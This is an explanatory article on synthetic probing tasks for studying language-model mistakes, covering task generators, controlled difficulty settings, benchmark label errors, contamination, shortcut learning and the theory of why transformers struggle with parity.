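# Synthetic probing tasks for studying language-model errors

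## What is a synthetic probing task, and why use one to study mistakes?

A synthetic probing task is a question that a computer program generates to test one ability or weakness of a language model. The program builds the question from randomly chosen parts, so it can work out the right answer and every step towards it. Researchers use these tasks to find out why language models give wrong answers. Exam questions and real work are much less suitable for this.

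A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. The text it starts from, called the prompt, is usually a question, often with instructions or a few solved examples. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which the text passes through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found that attention heads and other components make predictions independently. When the models they studied got the closing parentheses in a piece of code wrong, sound components also contributed to the prediction, but faulty ones outweighed them. So a model that makes a mistake may still have some of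 the ability the task requires.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the large models of the time would write such steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples, and that they solved more problems when they did. Researchers can also inspect the steps when an answer is wrong, although Wei and colleagues left open how to fully characterise the computation behind an answer.

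### A list of people and vegetables

A program can generate at least three questions about these five sentences: "Ana has a carrot. Ben has a hammer. Carla has an onion. David has a violin. Elena has a cabbage."

| Question | Ability | Right answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ana's item a vegetable? | Classification | Yes | Find Ana's item, classify it |
| How many people have a vegetable? | Counting | 3 | Classify five items, count the vegetables |
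| Is that number even? | Parity | No | Classify, count, decide whether 3 is even |

If a model answers that the number is even, it may have left out the onion and counted 2, or included the hammer and counted 4. It may also have counted correctly but called 3 even, or answered "even" without counting anything. Asking the other two questions about the same list narrows down the cause. The parity question alone can also miss mistakes, because a model that overlooks both the onion and the cabbage counts 1 and still correctly answers "odd".

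A task family is the set of questions that one generator can produce by changing its settings. A difficulty parameter is a setting that makes the question harder without changing the rule, such as the number of people. A distractor is material in the prompt that is irrelevant to the right answer but can lead to a particular wrong one. If the list also included "Ana's sister likes leeks," a model that answered 4 would have been misled by that sentence.

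### Why natural errors are hard to diagnose

A natural error is a mistake that a model makes on ordinary text or real work and that nobody deliberately caused. Researchers also study planted errors, which they train a model to make under a known condition. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural error on a problem that asks how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 and got 737, but then said that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. The model may have learned a habit of rounding up from school problems where that is correct, something about the number 737 may have triggered the error, or it may have been a one-off slip. We can't tell which explanation is right from one wrong answer, even if we can read the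 whole chain of thought.

In most cases, the cause of a mistake is less clear. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) points out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from formatting, calculation or noise in the dataset rather than faulty reasoning. The usual way to find the cause is to read the model's outputs. In *Error Analysis, a.k.a. actually looking at our output*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Allaway (2026) recalls the steps from her own work: look through the outputs by hand, notice error types (mistakes grouped by what went wrong), label them, then evaluate the model on each type. She adds that the process is often not straightforward. Because the error types are drawn from the same outputs they are supposed to explain, it is easy to find a pattern that isn't there.

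The model may also have seen the question before. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, and for a while it was the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from three companies, when prompted to recite the test's contents, could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. If a model has memorised some solutions, the problems it fails are partly the ones it happened not to memorise, so researchers learn little about which problems are hard for it by comparing its failures with its successes.

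The answer key may also be wrong. In the same audit, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) took three physics benchmarks built on public material and picked out questions where every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Physicists reviewed 152 such cases and found the model at fault in four. In the rest, either the benchmark was defective or the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader marked a rope tension of P/(3√6) wrong because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18.

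Both audits looked only at questions that a strong model kept failing, where defective questions are concentrated, so these shares do not describe whole benchmarks. But anyone studying a strong model's mistakes starts with these failed questions. Some of the failures are real errors. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol still missed about a fifth of the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written test. Older and easier tests also contain defective questions. Vendrow and colleagues compared average error counts before and after cleaning fourteen text benchmarks, and in eight of them more than half of the apparent errors were caused by faults in the benchmark.

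### What a generator supplies

*ReSyn* (2026), a system that produces such generators automatically, splits a generator into three functions. The first draws random instances at a given difficulty level, the second turns an instance into a question in ordinary language, and the third checks any proposed answer against the instance. In the vegetable-list example, an instance is a table of people and items, and the checker counts the rows whose item is on the vegetable list.

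The answer key therefore comes from a rule, and nobody has to label anything by hand. This works well, though not perfectly. The benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned included three logic sets generated by programs, with 200 questions from each. Two had no bad questions, and the third, on counting objects, had nine. A rule can be wrong or overlook something that matters, and the same fault then recurs everywhere the rule applies. If the program classes tomatoes as vegetables, it will mark down every model that calls them fruit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that such construction artifacts were the most common source of wrong labels among the items it flagged. In one benchmark, a template paired a detailed answer containing a deliberate flaw with a very short answer and marked the short one as better, even though its shortness could be the worse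 defect.

The generator also supplies the intermediate steps, which makes it possible to sort failures by rule. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated benchmark for reasoning in which new arguments can defeat earlier conclusions, sorts 11,671 failed answers from 20 model configurations. Wrong judgments about the claims account for 82.6% of them. Only 6 answers had the right content in the wrong layout, so formatting, a common excuse for low scores, explains almost none of the failures with a known cause. The cause is unknown for another 10.4% of the answers, which broke off, could not be read or had no answer section.

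A program can generate new questions with almost no effort. Vendrow and colleagues used one to follow up the school-bus question with similar problems whose right answer was a prime number, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same rounding error on 20% of them. The error was recurring and more common when the answer had few divisors, a pattern nobody would have guessed from the original question. The researchers also generated versions of a reading question about which of two events happened second. Three models failed on more than 85% of these, nearly always by naming the first event. Generating questions also makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, since a random list of names and objects is unlikely to have appeared in its training data. However, the template may well have appeared there, and a popular one almost certainly has.

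Synthetic tasks help find the causes of mistakes mainly because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) uses the same instruction throughout, to give the number of items inside a pair of brackets, and varies the items: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words in mixed scripts, or random strings of letters and digits. Each condition has 20 lists for every length from 3 to 15, which makes 1,300 prompts in total. If a model does worse on random strings than on common words at the same length, the additional errors cannot come from counting itself. This comparison still changes more than one thing, because random strings are both less familiar and harder to divide into tokens. The rare words are meant to help separate these two factors.

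The same logic applies to other settings and to training. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives models a complete arithmetic procedure and varies its length and how far back the model must look for an earlier result. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) holds the model and training procedure fixed and changes only the mix of easy and hard problems in the synthetic training data. With natural text, researchers can measure when a model learned something, but they can hardly change the text's difficulty without changing other things too.

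### bAbI, HANS and the coin

Synthetic tasks are older than language models. One example is the exclusive-or problem, which helped motivate neural networks. The task is to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which is a parity problem with two items.

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, an influential early set of reading and reasoning tasks built to detect which skills a system lacks. Weston and colleagues objected that a single question in existing sets might require resolving a pronoun, making a deduction and using common sense, which made a failure hard to interpret. They wrote a small simulation, much like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program turns events into sentences, generates questions about the state of the world, and records both the true answers and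 the sentences that support them. Each of the 20 tasks is meant to check one skill. Task 7, for example, tests counting by asking how many objects Daniel is holding after he has picked up several and dropped one.

The design exposed a fault that the team had not expected in their own model, a Memory Network. It scored 47% on yes/no questions, about what guessing would give (the chance level). They traced this to a scoring function that could not relate the question, the supporting fact and the answer at once. Versions with a more flexible function scored 100%. Counting was harder to fix, and their best model needed 10,000 training examples to reach the 95% pass mark, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary.

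Weston and colleagues argued that a system that fails one of the tasks will probably fail on real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that passes them all may still be far from full reasoning. They saw the tasks as a complement to real data, not a replacement for it. How well failure on a toy task predicts failure on real problems depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. The tasks' small vocabulary is one reason to doubt their validity. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which still uses bAbI in expanded form, describes it as good for systematic evaluation but potentially limiting for generalisation.

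McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed HANS by starting with a suspected cause of mistakes and working out which mistakes it would produce. Their paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion whose words all occur in the first sentence. That shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the conclusion is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same conclusion when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the usual training data, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it.

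For each of three shortcuts, the researchers wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. Four models that did well on the ordinary test were almost always right where the shortcut gave the right label. Where it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models must have been following something systematic. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors, since linguists got 97% right and crowd workers 76%, with the crowd workers' mistakes spread evenly over both labels. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the failures went away, which suggests that the data was a large part of the cause, although some of the improvement did not carry over to sentence types they had held back.

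The coin-flip task comes from the chain-of-thought paper. A coin starts heads up, one person flips it, another does not, and the model must decide whether it is still heads up. Wei and colleagues built the task to test symbolic reasoning that people find easy, and to see whether a model given worked examples with two people could solve harder questions with more. Their largest model could already do the two-person version without a chain of thought. The worked solution is to count the flips and use whether the number is odd or even to decide if the coin is still heads up. The task is therefore a test of parity, and the people's names don't affect the answer.

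The original data were not public, so *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) rebuilt them from a template with four random names, each followed by a random choice between flipping and not flipping. Of the 16 possible patterns, 8 contain an even number of flips, so the chance level is 50% if both choices are equally likely. The rebuilt version also specifies that "flip" means "reverse", presumably because flipping a coin ordinarily means tossing it, which would leave the question without a definite answer.

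### Two meanings of "probe"

In a "synthetic probing task", the probe is the question, and the model's answer is the evidence. Researchers also use "probe" for a classifier that they train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines this kind of probe as a function g, separate from the model f, that maps f_l(x), the activations at layer l for an input x, to some property z. For the vegetable list, z could be the number of people with a vegetable, and g would try to recover 3 from the activations at the end of the last sentence. When g is a simple linear classifier or regression, it is a linear probe. Confusingly, Belinkov also uses "probing task" for the mapping from activations to the property.

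As McCoy and colleagues noted, a behavioural test works on any system that gives answers, even one made of hand-written rules, whereas a probing classifier needs internal vectors. The two methods also support different conclusions. If a linear probe recovers 3 while the model answers 4, the information was present in the activations, but the model may not have been using it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation between the activations and the property. They have to intervene on the activations to learn whether the property affects the answer.

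## How is a task family built so that difficulty can be set?

The generator for the vegetable list fills the template "{person} has {item}." with words from pools of first names, vegetables, and other items such as hammers and violins. The answer is the number of people whose item came from the vegetable pool. The version below also adds sentences that don't affect the answer. Five are distractors about what someone's sister likes, and the rest are filler, such as remarks about the weather.

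```
MAKE_QUESTION(n_people, share, extra_kind, seed)
    start the random number generator from seed
    people = n_people different names from NAMES
    for each person in people:
        with probability share: item = random entry of VEGETABLES
        otherwise:              item = random entry of OTHER_ITEMS
        add "{person} has {item}." to text
    answer = number of people whose item is in VEGETABLES
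    repeat 5 times:
        like = random entry of LIKES[extra_kind]
        add "{random person}'s sister likes {like}." to text
    add sentences from FILLER until text has 50 sentences
    shuffle text
    question = "How many of these people have a vegetable?
                End with 'Answer:' and a number."
    return text, question, answer, items, order of sentences

SCORE(reply, answer)
    found = the number after the last "Answer:" in reply
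    if there is none:  return "unreadable"
    if found = answer: return "right"
    otherwise:         return "wrong"
```

The difficulty parameters are the number of people, the share of them who get a vegetable, and the kind of distractor. The share is a probability because, if the program gave exactly half of 10 people a vegetable, the answer would always be 5 and a model could get full marks without reading the list. The seed is a number that fixes all the random choices, so anyone can recreate a question from its settings and seed. *ArgGYM* identifies its questions in much the same way, and also rejects any candidate question that doesn't require the kind of reasoning its task is meant to test.

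The question's wording has to match the rule. For example, if the text mentions that Ana's sister likes leeks, "How many vegetables are there?" is ambiguous, but "How many of these people have a vegetable?" is not.

The parser, the part of the program that reads the model's reply, can cause errors of its own. The parser above would mark "Answer: seven" as unreadable. *ReSyn* found that an earlier paper had underestimated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, because its parser searched for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is". When the model was told to put its answer between two markers and the parser accepted "Alice" as well as "(A) Alice", the score rose from 62.7% to 70.4%, though the new prompt may account for some of the rise. It is safer to count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, since a limit on output length can also cut a reply off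 before the answer.

### Four settings that are easy to confuse

A longer list usually means a longer text with more distractors. If accuracy falls as the list grows from 5 people to 40, the cause could be the length of the list, the length of the text or the number of distractors.

| Setting | How to change it in the vegetable list | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Add people | Number of sentences, distractors |
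| Length of text | Add filler | People, distractors |
| Similarity of distractors | The sister likes chess, cheese or leeks | Number of distractors, length |
| Position | Move the people with vegetables to the start, middle or end | Every sentence |

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, put a target problem among distractors, which are other problems that the model should ignore. They varied the number of distractors and, separately, how closely they resembled the target, with 200 base problems for each comparison. In their data, the prompt with more distractors was always longer, so that comparison mixes number with length. Prompt length predicted which prompt had the more similar distractors no better than chance. More similar distractors lowered accuracy on word problems and especially on analogies, but not on a task where the names in the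 question already identified the relevant facts.

Sentence order also affects accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled together the sentences of all the problems in a prompt, average accuracy on word problems fell from 89.5% to 55.1%.

Similarity can be varied in more than one way. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked models to find one record among 300. They padded the records to a fixed length and placed the right one equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Claude Sonnet 4 found it every time among unrelated records, but only 88.9% of the time when the other records had the same format and described different people. When the other people shared the right person's surname, accuracy was 100%. GPT-4.1 scored 96.7% with the same format and 98.3% with the shared surname. Only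 the drop for Claude was statistically significant, so the ranking of the two kinds of similarity by difficulty is tentative.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tries to isolate length by keeping the evidence in one block and inserting distracting text between it and the question. This also moves the evidence further from the question, so length and distance vary together. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) fixes the length and the task, and varies the position of the answer and the density of distractors. In the one model tested this way, accuracy was lower when distractors were denser.

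No design can hold everything fixed at once. The generator above always writes 50 sentences, so the amount of filler falls as the list of people grows, from 40 sentences for a list of 5 people to 5 sentences for a list of 40. A researcher who suspects that filler matters would need a second set of questions in which the text grows with the list.

Many generators have a single difficulty setting instead. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), one number controls several factors at once, such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables and the length of a plan. This helps keep questions at the right level for a model during training, but makes it hard to tell why accuracy falls. In *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 hand-written generators, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) separate difficulty parameters from structural ones, such as the number of dimensions, and from stylistic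 ones, such as variable names. They say the stylistic parameters do not affect difficulty. Stylistic changes do leave the underlying rule unchanged, but a model may still find some names harder than others. *ArgGYM* makes a more cautious claim about its 15 configurations, describing them as increasingly rich in structure rather than calibrated for difficulty.

### Twenty-four cells

A factorial design uses every combination of the chosen settings. Suppose the lists have 5, 10, 20 or 40 people, the share with a vegetable is one fifth or one half, and the distractor is that the sisters like chess, cheese or leeks. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, or cells, and 2,400 questions if each cell has 100. Every list length occurs equally often with every share and every kind of distractor, so a difference in results between lengths cannot come from the share or the distractor. The design can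 also show that settings interact. For example, leeks might cause no extra errors in a list of 5 people but many in a list of 40. A researcher who started from a 5-person list and changed one setting at a time would miss this.

The accuracy in each cell is an estimate, because another 100 random questions would give a slightly different result. If a model answers a proportion p of N independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 80 right answers out of 100, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 8 points, so the true accuracy is plausibly anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 20 questions, the usual number per setting in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the interval would extend 17.5 points either way. That is enough to detect a fall from nearly perfect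 accuracy to nearly zero, but not a 10-point difference.

This formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain that accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though the model's true accuracy could be below 100%. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that works better near 0% and 100%. For 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%, and for 100 out of 100, from 96% to 100%.

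In another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues, GPT-4o retrieved a fact from 100 sentences in 10 out of 10 trials, and in 8 out of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. The Wilson intervals are 72% to 100% and 49% to 94%, so the drop between 100 and 300 sentences could easily be chance.

Even with correct intervals, about one of the 24 will miss the true value. Averages over several cells are more precise. At 80% accuracy, the 600 questions for each list length give an interval of about 3 points either way, and the 1,200 for each share give about 2 points either way.

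Using the same lists in each condition also makes differences easier to detect. The program chooses the people and their items before the distractors, so it can produce one list in three versions, with chess, cheese and leeks. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 lists right with chess and 70 with leeks. If the two conditions used different lists, the interval for the 10-point drop would be about 12 points either way, so the drop might not be real. If they used the same lists, and 12 went from right to wrong while 2 went from wrong to right, the interval would be only about 7 points either way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing questions and averaging over repeated answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

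However, results from three versions of one list tend to be correlated, as do ten answers to the same question, so an average over them needs a clustered standard error, which accounts for this correlation. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, the clustered error can be more than three times the naive one when a model answers the same items repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases, and one for calculating in advance the smallest difference a test can detect.

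### Guessing, names and matched pairs

A model can reach 41% accuracy on a counting task without counting. When a list has 5 people and the share is one fifth, the most common answer is 1, and a model that always answers 1 will be right 41% of the time. With 10 people and a share of one half, always answering 5 is right 25% of the time. The chance level should therefore be reported alongside the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, *ReSyn* reports 8.8% for random guessing and 13.1% for the most common answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.2%, between the two.

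*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) uses Cohen's kappa to compare tasks with different chance levels. The formula is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed accuracy and Pₑ is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 80% on balanced yes/no questions gives κ = 0.6.

"Balanced" means that each answer is correct equally often, which random generation does not guarantee. If each of n people has a vegetable with probability p, the number of vegetables is even with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2. For p = 1/2 this is 50%, but for p = 1/10 it is 66% with 5 people and almost exactly 50% with 40. In the second case, a model that always answered "even" would therefore score lower on longer lists, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that long lists are hard for it. A generator can prevent this by first choosing "odd" or "even" with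 a coin toss, then redrawing the list until it matches.

Names need controls as well. For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They checked that each name is a single token in every model they tested, so that all names take up the same amount of the input. They also reserved some names and objects for a private test set, where a method that works only for familiar names will fail.

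In one of their tasks, the model completes a sentence that says Nick and John spent time at a car dealership and stops at "Nick offered a nail to". The correct completion is "John". For each prompt, they created eight counterfactuals, which are versions that differ from it in a chosen way. Four are below, and the other four combine these changes.

| Change | Names in the first clause | Who offers the nail | Right completion |
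|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nick and John | Nick | John |
| New names | Max and Fred | Max | Fred |
| Names in the other order | John and Nick | Nick | John |
| The other person gives | Nick and John | John | Nick |
| A third person gives | Nick and John | Bob | None |

A model that always repeated the second name would be right in the first two rows and wrong in the third and fourth. Without the third and fourth rows, its answers would suggest that it tracked who was giving what to whom. In the vegetable list, changing "Ben has a hammer" to "Ben has a leek" should raise the answer by exactly 1. If the answer stays the same, the model has probably left out Ben's item or failed to classify the leek as a vegetable.

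Changing only one thing in a prompt is harder than it looks. One of the benchmark's arithmetic prompts asks for 27 + 64, and the counterfactual that changes the last digit of the first number asks for 24 + 64. This also removes the carry, so a model might get the second sum right because it has one step fewer. Another task states the color of an object and then asks for it in a multiple-choice question. Llama 3.1 8B got 92% of the original questions right, 70% when Mueller and colleagues changed only the object (a pink banana), 72% when they changed only the color (yellow salmon meat), and 96% when they changed both (a yellow banana). The answer is always in the prompt, so the model's knowledge of real bananas and salmon presumably interfered. There were only 50 questions, and two other models showed little or no such effect.

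### How shortcuts enter a generator

The parity lists with a share of one tenth have a shortcut, a feature that helps predict the answer without the intended reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a less obvious shortcut in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their program generated logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a statement that either followed from them or did not. The statement followed in 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the number of rules helps predict the answer under nearly any natural sampling method.

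They trained BERT, an early language model, on such puzzles. It scored 95.5% on new puzzles from the same generator that needed six steps of reasoning, but 57.3% on puzzles that followed the same logic and came from a different sampling method. The second score rose to 68.1% when they removed the link between the answer and the number of rules for puzzles with up to 80 rules, which required generating ten times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. Removing several such shortcuts together requires far more puzzles. To balance the answers for one particular number of facts, they would have needed at least 5.5 times as many puzzles, and to balance them for one combination of three features, at least 55.6 times as many.

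Nobody can remove every shortcut, so researchers need ways to find the important ones. One way is to train a simple program on surface features and see how well it predicts the answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 19 benchmarks, mostly with counts of words and word pairs, and their programs predicted the answers well on several. Some language models also did better on the questions the programs got right, although the pattern was not consistent.

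This method finds only the shortcuts that its features can express. Pacchiardi and colleagues rated CLadder, a generator of yes/no questions about cause and effect, as one of the least vulnerable to shortcuts. Clarke, Karn and colleagues later found, in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), that many of its questions could be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asked about an increase or a decrease. Word counts cannot capture that comparison. A random forest (a simple classifier made of many decision trees) predicted 87% of the answers from the probabilities and other surface features.

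Another test is to delete something that the intended reasoning requires. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Yet small details could have large effects. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over repeated runs. On a nearly identical question with other variable names, its accuracy was only 8% before any deletion. These results are strong evidence that the models were not doing the full causal calculation, but they don't show what the models were doing instead. On a separate benchmark of causal questions, the leading models scored near chance, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored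 79.1%, so the models were apparently not using the same features as the forest.

### Why a new question can still be familiar

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination with the test data, where a model has seen the questions themselves, from task contamination, where it has seen many others of the same kind. A model that has seen only a few school maths problems may need to reason to solve the next one, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar pattern. A generator does nothing to prevent task contamination, so Stojanovski and colleagues are only partly right when they write that generating questions eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two are identical. A public generator can even make task contamination worse, since anyone can use it to produce training data.

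Reasoning Gym was made for that purpose. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) selects 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, including counting letters, counting legs and counting the 1s in a binary number. A model trained on these tasks has practised counting in those formats, so its errors on them may reveal little about how it counts elsewhere.

To measure how much such practice can help, Clarke and colleagues tested four models that had probably never seen CLadder on 9,866 newly generated questions. The models scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 labelled examples from the generator, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000, above 94%. Testing on new questions therefore did not remove the advantage of having learned the generator's patterns. Copies of CLadder are widespread, but it is unknown whether the leading commercial models learned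 these patterns in the same way, because their training data are not public.

The best protection is to keep the generator and everything it has produced private. If it is already public, Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a guide to the validity of benchmarks, advises developers to test for contamination and hold back some questions. Secrecy would not help much with a family as simple as the vegetable list, because textbooks and puzzles often contain lists of people and their belongings. It makes more sense to vary the template too and check whether the errors stay the same.

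### Generators that a model writes

The Reasoning Gym team wrote more than 100 generators by hand. *ReSyn* uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for most of this work. For each of about 100 keywords, such as "counting" or "set classification", the model writes eight programs that generate and check questions. It then reviews the code and the questions for ambiguity and loopholes, and can revise any program that fails. Finally, it tries to solve questions from each program at five difficulty levels. *ReSyn* keeps a program only if the success rate falls significantly as the level rises, which removes most tasks that are trivial or impossible. Of roughly 800 programs, 418 remained.

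In one surviving program, the task is to find the path with the lowest total through a square grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The side of the grid is the difficulty level plus 2, so as the level rises, the grid grows from 9 numbers to 49, the path grows from 5 numbers to 13, and the prompt gets longer. Here again, a single setting changes several things at once, which suits the purpose of *ReSyn*, training models, better than it suits the study of errors. To use the program for diagnosis, a researcher would have to add separate settings for grid size and text length.

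The last filter checks that a higher setting makes the questions harder, a step that designers of hand-written families often skip. But it checks this for only one model. A family that gets steadily harder for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, may be trivial at every level for a current model, so researchers need to recheck the levels for each model they study.

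## What do mistakes on parity tasks show?

A string of bits (0s and 1s) has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. The coin-flip task is the same problem in ordinary language, with a 1 for each person who flips the coin. Nested negations are another version, as Hahn (2019) pointed out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, because they cancel out only when there is an even number of them.

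Parity is demanding because changing any single bit changes the answer, however long the string is. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a model that reads 19 of 20 bits correctly and skips the last one will do no better than chance. If the task were counting the 1s, the same model would be off by at most one.

### How small misreadings add up

Suppose a model misreads each of n items with probability e, independently, and makes no other mistakes. Two misreadings cancel out, so the final answer is wrong only if the number of misreadings is odd. Let qₙ be the probability of that. There are two ways to have an odd number after n items: it was already odd and the model reads the last item correctly, or it was even and the model misreads the last item. So

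qₙ = qₙ₋₁(1 − e) + (1 − qₙ₋₁)e,

which rearranges to 1 − 2qₙ = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2qₙ₋₁). With no items there is nothing to misread, so q₀ = 0. Applying the rule n times gives

qₙ = (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2.

If a model has a 2% chance of misreading each of 20 items, and the misreadings are independent, its parity answer is wrong about 28% of the time. The error rate is (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2, where e is the misreading rate and n is the number of items. Here (1 − 2e)ⁿ is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44.

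| Items | At least one misreading | Wrong parity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 40 | 55% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |

As n grows, (1 − 2e)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the error rate approaches one half. A model can therefore score at chance level on 100 items while reading 98% of them correctly. A score near 50% does not show that the model cannot read the items or combine them.

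Real misreadings are rarely independent. A model that doesn't treat onions as vegetables will misread every onion in the list, and the errors from two onions will cancel out. The formula is also specific to parity, since on most tasks with many steps a second mistake does not correct the first.

### A transformer can compute parity, but only just

There is another, theoretical reason to expect errors, even if the model reads every bit correctly. An attention head takes a weighted average over positions, and the weights add up to 1. If the head has to take all n bits into account, each gets a weight of about 1/n, so a single bit has less influence in a longer string. Hahn proved a similar result for whole transformers, showing that changing one input symbol changes the final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But flipping one bit reverses the correct answer to a parity task,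 so on long strings the transformer must give "odd" and "even" nearly equal probabilities. Its cross-entropy, a penalty that is high when the right answer gets a low probability, then approaches the value for guessing.

This limits a model's confidence, but its accuracy can still be perfect. If a model gives "odd" a probability of 50.01% whenever that is right and 49.99% whenever it is wrong, its preferred answer is always correct. Hahn proved that transformers must get some parities wrong, but only for hard attention, a simplified version in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. In that version, fixing a small share of the bits in the right way makes the heads attend to those bits, layer by layer. The output then depends on a limited number of the remaining bits, however many there are. Ordinary language models use soft attention, which averages over positions,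 and Hahn noted that proving equally strong limits for it would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a soft-attention transformer by hand that computes parity for strings of any length. It has two layers. A head in the first layer averages over the whole string to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s. The network after it marks position k, so if there are six 1s it marks the sixth position, whatever bit is there. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions, and the difference between them reveals whether the marked position is odd or even. If n (the length including a start marker) is even, the final score is

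s = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2 tanh(c)/n²,

where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. The score is positive when k is odd and negative when k is even. The transformer got every test string right, at lengths up to 1,000. But the score shrinks so fast that, for n = 100 and c = 1, the right answer gets a probability of only about 50.004%.

Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales activations, can in theory make the answer as confident as desired. In practice, implementations add a small constant for numerical stability, which means confidence still falls as strings get longer.

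### Why training rarely finds the solution

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their hand-built one. None learned parity, and neither did transformers trained with many other settings. The reason may be that a small error in a weight can change the answer. If the weight that computes k/n in the hand-built transformer is 2% too large, the transformer treats a string with fifty 1s as having fifty-one, and the answer flips. Chiang and Cholak concluded that whether a network can compute a function, whether it can do so confidently, and whether it can learn to do so are separate questions.

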